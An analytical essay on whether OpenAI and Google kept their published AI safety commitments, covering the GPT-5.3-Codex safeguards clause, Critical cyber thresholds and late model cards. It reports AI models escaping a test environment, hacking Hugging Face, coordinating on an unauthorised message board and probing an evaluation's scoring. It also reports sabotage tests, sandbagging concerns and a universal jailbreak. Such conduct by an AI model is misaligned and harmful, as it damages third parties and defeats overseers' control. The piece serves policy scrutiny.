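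The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore SB 53, by going ahead without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had defended itself in a note in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

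### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's reading has some merit. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only risk in that row that comes from the model itself depends on autonomy. A model that loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to be able to copy itself out of a data centre.

But the framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, limiting this requirement to large-scale internal deployment and the one above it to external deployment, but it didn't mention autonomy there. An appendix also lists five claims that OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough at the High level. The first is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, with evaluations suggested as evidence. If a model without autonomy needed no safeguards, OpenAI would hardly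 ever have a reason to make that claim. The appendix makes more sense if every model with High cyber capability needs a safeguards case, and lack of autonomy is one way to make it.

At least one outsider read the clause this way before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large internal deployments. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded in 2026 that the language was not ambiguous.

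A second table in the framework is less helpful. In its row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a misalignment report if a model has High capability in any tracked category. The requirement could apply to every such model or only to those with long-range autonomy, and it appears in a column headed "Potential response".

Under the Midas Project's reading, the finding against OpenAI is nearly complete, because the company has said that its monitoring fell short. OpenAI could still argue that its internal use of the model wasn't "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define. That argument would be awkward, because OpenAI used the same term in the system card to describe the system that monitored this use.

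### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

A reviewer who gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt should accept its reading and ask whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no threshold for such autonomy and no robust evaluations of it. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. The evidence OpenAI published, together with the TerminalBench score that Mowshowitz quotes, gives some support to both answers.

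| Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8 | More autonomy, though one success in 16 tries counted as a pass and real targets are better defended |
| US government testers saw it make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours | More autonomy |
| It scored 77.3% on TerminalBench, up from 64% | More autonomy, but OpenAI had set no pass mark |
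| It solved none of the challenges in a multi-stage hacking test by the security firm Irregular | Less autonomy |

The definitions also pose a problem for OpenAI. The company said it could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations end to end. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out enough steps for a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The two capabilities differ, because some attacks require a longer campaign or deceiving an employee. But without a good test that separates them, it is hard to be unsure whether the model can automate cyber operations and still be confident that it lacks long-range autonomy.

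OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because its tests hadn't demonstrated any. Mowshowitz argues that if OpenAI couldn't rule out autonomy either, it had to assume the model had it. That policy is safer, but the framework doesn't state it as a rule for autonomy, so a reviewer who enforced it would be applying a criterion from outside the framework.

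Apollo Research's pre-release tests gave another reason for caution. When told to sabotage another AI model, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the best of ten attempts, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of those. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived people covertly, which is somewhat reassuring about its inclinations.

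OpenAI therefore probably broke the clause as written, and outsiders can't determine whether it complied with the meaning it says it intended. The spokesperson said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement on autonomy. Their reasons would be the best evidence available, but the system card doesn't include them.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by amending the clause before the release and giving its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, complained that OpenAI had instead described a clear criterion as ambiguous. The note in the system card doesn't count as an amendment. OpenAI promised the clearer wording only for future versions, so the April 2025 text still applies.

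When Nolan asked, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California's November suit against OpenAI brings no claim under SB 53. Mowshowitz doubts that the prospect of a few million dollars in fines would delay a release by even a day. He also points out an unfortunate incentive, since OpenAI got into trouble by making a good promise and then admitting what it had not done.

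### The Critical threshold after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that several experts thought the models had reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" that level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't cross the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

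A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems in the real world.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the attack, because the models had worked alone over a weekend and chained several unknown flaws together. But he acknowledged that the flaws might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

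That doubt affects only the first route, which is already harder for the critics because one break-in doesn't show an ability to exploit "many" critical systems. The second route fits the facts better. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cited Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 attack actions over several days. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. It remains unsettled whether the strategy was "novel" and the target "hardened". These words matter because High already covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but the framework doesn't define these terms.

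OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but promised to publish a technical report after its review. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but did not say whether it had reassessed the model after the attack. It gave no rating for the unreleased model. It said it could not rule out Critical capability in a third model, Astra, which had not been involved in the attack.

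By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI had put at that level, so OpenAI had evidently not put the unreleased model from the attack there. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to the public as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The critics were talking about other models, so this doesn't vindicate them, but it makes their claim less far-fetched, since OpenAI reached the same conclusion about Astra within six weeks.

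### Whether OpenAI had to stop developing Astra

OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model only until it has "specified" good enough safeguards. It could resume work once it had written the standard down, although a separate clause requires sufficient safeguards to be in place during development as well.

In August OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. These were real sacrifices, but the pauses were partial. If being unable to rule out a level is enough to trigger its safeguards, as OpenAI had decided for High in February, the duty to halt lasted from about 7 August until OpenAI finished specifying the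 Critical standard. An auditor could determine whether OpenAI met that duty from the date on the standard and the training records for August, but neither is public.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it, two weeks before OpenAI designated Astra. This wasn't a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation and not made a promise. But if OpenAI had finished the update, outsiders would have known what a Critical safeguard was before the company needed one.

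The attack also weakened OpenAI's position on the February clause. Johnston argued that a model that had hacked another company for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. GPT-5.6 Sol was already rated High, so even on OpenAI's reading the misalignment safeguards would apply if the model had contributed that autonomy and staff used it on a large scale. OpenAI might answer that a hacking test isn't a deployment. It can also point out that, in another case, it limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks and paused access when the model failed in new ways, which suggests it took the risk seriously at least once.

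The official response to the attack has not depended on any of these clauses. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to consumer protection and data privacy laws, and California's suit also relies on general laws. Neither requires anyone to decide whether the models were Critical.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

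Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days later. The first card, six pages long, left out the results of tests under Google's own safety framework. After people had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks, Google published fuller documents showing that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though it had not reached the critical level.

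In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. That spring, Google had said the model card was missing because the release was experimental, and that it had tested the model for safety before launch.

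In Seoul, Google agreed to be publicly transparent about how it carried out its other promises, including the one to assess risks before deployment, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. In the 2023 White House commitments, it promised to publish reports covering the safety evaluations and limitations of all significant new public model releases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more capable than the frontier models of 2023, so the White House promise applied to it.

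Neither text has a deadline. Read literally, both allow a report to come out three weeks or three years after the model's release, which can't be what the signatories meant. Courts usually read a contract without a deadline as requiring performance within a reasonable time, and a reviewer can apply the same standard. A safety report is mainly useful to people deciding whether and how to use a model, so it should come out at about the time they can start using it.

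By that standard Google was late, but not by enough to show that it never meant to comply. The finding depends on a deadline the reviewer supplied, and Google could fairly reply that its competitors were not always on time either. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Calling the model "experimental" is a weaker defence. The White House promise covers public releases, and anyone could use the model in Google's app within days. If a company could postpone its report by changing a label, the promise would bind it only when it chose. However, nobody has shown that Google skipped pre-deployment testing. The dispute is about when it told people the results.

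A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. Gallagher reports that the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

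If Google did run the further evaluations before the update, it kept this promise, because the quoted clause requires it to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. But outsiders have only a spokesperson's word that the tests took place, and the first answer gave them little reason to trust the second.

### What outsiders with access have found

A few reviewers have seen material withheld from the public. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and gave METR an unredacted version. METR criticised parts of the argument but agreed that the risk was very low, though not zero. Because METR had seen the full report, its agreement gave readers some reason to think that the redacted passages didn't contradict that conclusion.

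METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 depended more on access provided by OpenAI. A model might do badly on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because it is holding back, and test scores alone don't distinguish the two. METR could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about whether anything in training might have made that reasoning misleading. Those answers made METR more confident in its conclusion that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. But METR couldn't check all of OpenAI's answers, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text before METR published it.

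An investigation with inside access corrected the public account of the attack on Hugging Face. The state attorneys general had written that the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key so that the agent could cheat on its test. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. It also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Outsiders could hardly have learned any of this from what was visible to Hugging Face.

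Giving outside testers access to a model doesn't guarantee that their findings will have consequences. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours trying to bypass its safeguards against malicious hacking. OpenAI reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak, a single message that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Given up to 200 tries per request, it worked on about 78% of them. OpenAI's own testers found six more that worked on every example tested. OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks were not a reason to delay the release, because users who succeeded would still face monitoring and bans, and its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That may be right, but the full report behind the decision is confidential, and outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks would have led OpenAI to delay.

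These reviewers assessed how dangerous a model was, or what had happened in an incident. None set out to check compliance with a framework clause by clause. Their work shows that companies can let outsiders see sensitive material without disaster, but it does not resolve the disputes about GPT-5.3-Codex and the Critical threshold.

### Who may interpret a framework

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is uncertain. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions about releases and appoints the group's members, who cannot block a decision. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI gives outsiders no role in these decisions.

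These rules determine what OpenAI's staff do, but they can't determine what the company promised the public. When OpenAI explains its "intended meaning", it describes what its drafters had in mind, which readers had no way to know. Drafts or staff guidance from April 2025 that mention the autonomy condition would be good evidence that the company's account is honest, but the published clause doesn't contain that condition.

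When interpreting contracts, courts mostly ask what a reasonable reader would have understood. If standard terms remain ambiguous, they often choose the reading that is worse for whoever wrote them, since the writer could have been clearer. It makes sense for a reviewer of public commitments to read more charitably before accusing a company of breaking its word, because the accusation is serious and the reviewer may have misread the text. The stricter rule is more suitable for deciding what the company should do next. A developer that finds its own clause ambiguous just before a release can follow the more cautious reading while it fixes the wording.

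A company can also dispute which of its documents is binding. In February the Midas Project treated OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as binding under SB 53, but in July Nolan described it as a voluntary commitment. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties, and noted that the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond them. If a similar dispute arose now, OpenAI might argue that any broken promise was in the voluntary document. Gallagher criticises Anthropic for the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework*, published shortly before SB 53 took effect, defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them.

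Gallagher also points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model is released, and suggests following the example of accounting. In the United States, a private board with technical expertise writes the accounting rules under SEC supervision, and a task force helps it with questions the rules leave open. The policy analyst Dean Ball has objected that AI changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards, and that technologists should lead. A body that only interpreted companies' existing promises would largely avoid this objection, because it wouldn't have to set any standards.

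Such a body could probably have settled the meaning of "in conjunction with" quickly, but it would have needed the test results to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Even those might not have been enough, because OpenAI had no proper test for it.

Until someone sets one up, outsiders can question companies early. OpenAI published the disputed clause ten months before it mattered. If a reviewer had asked then whether a model without long-range autonomy needed the safeguards, and OpenAI had answered publicly, nobody could have suspected OpenAI of choosing its answer to fit a release.
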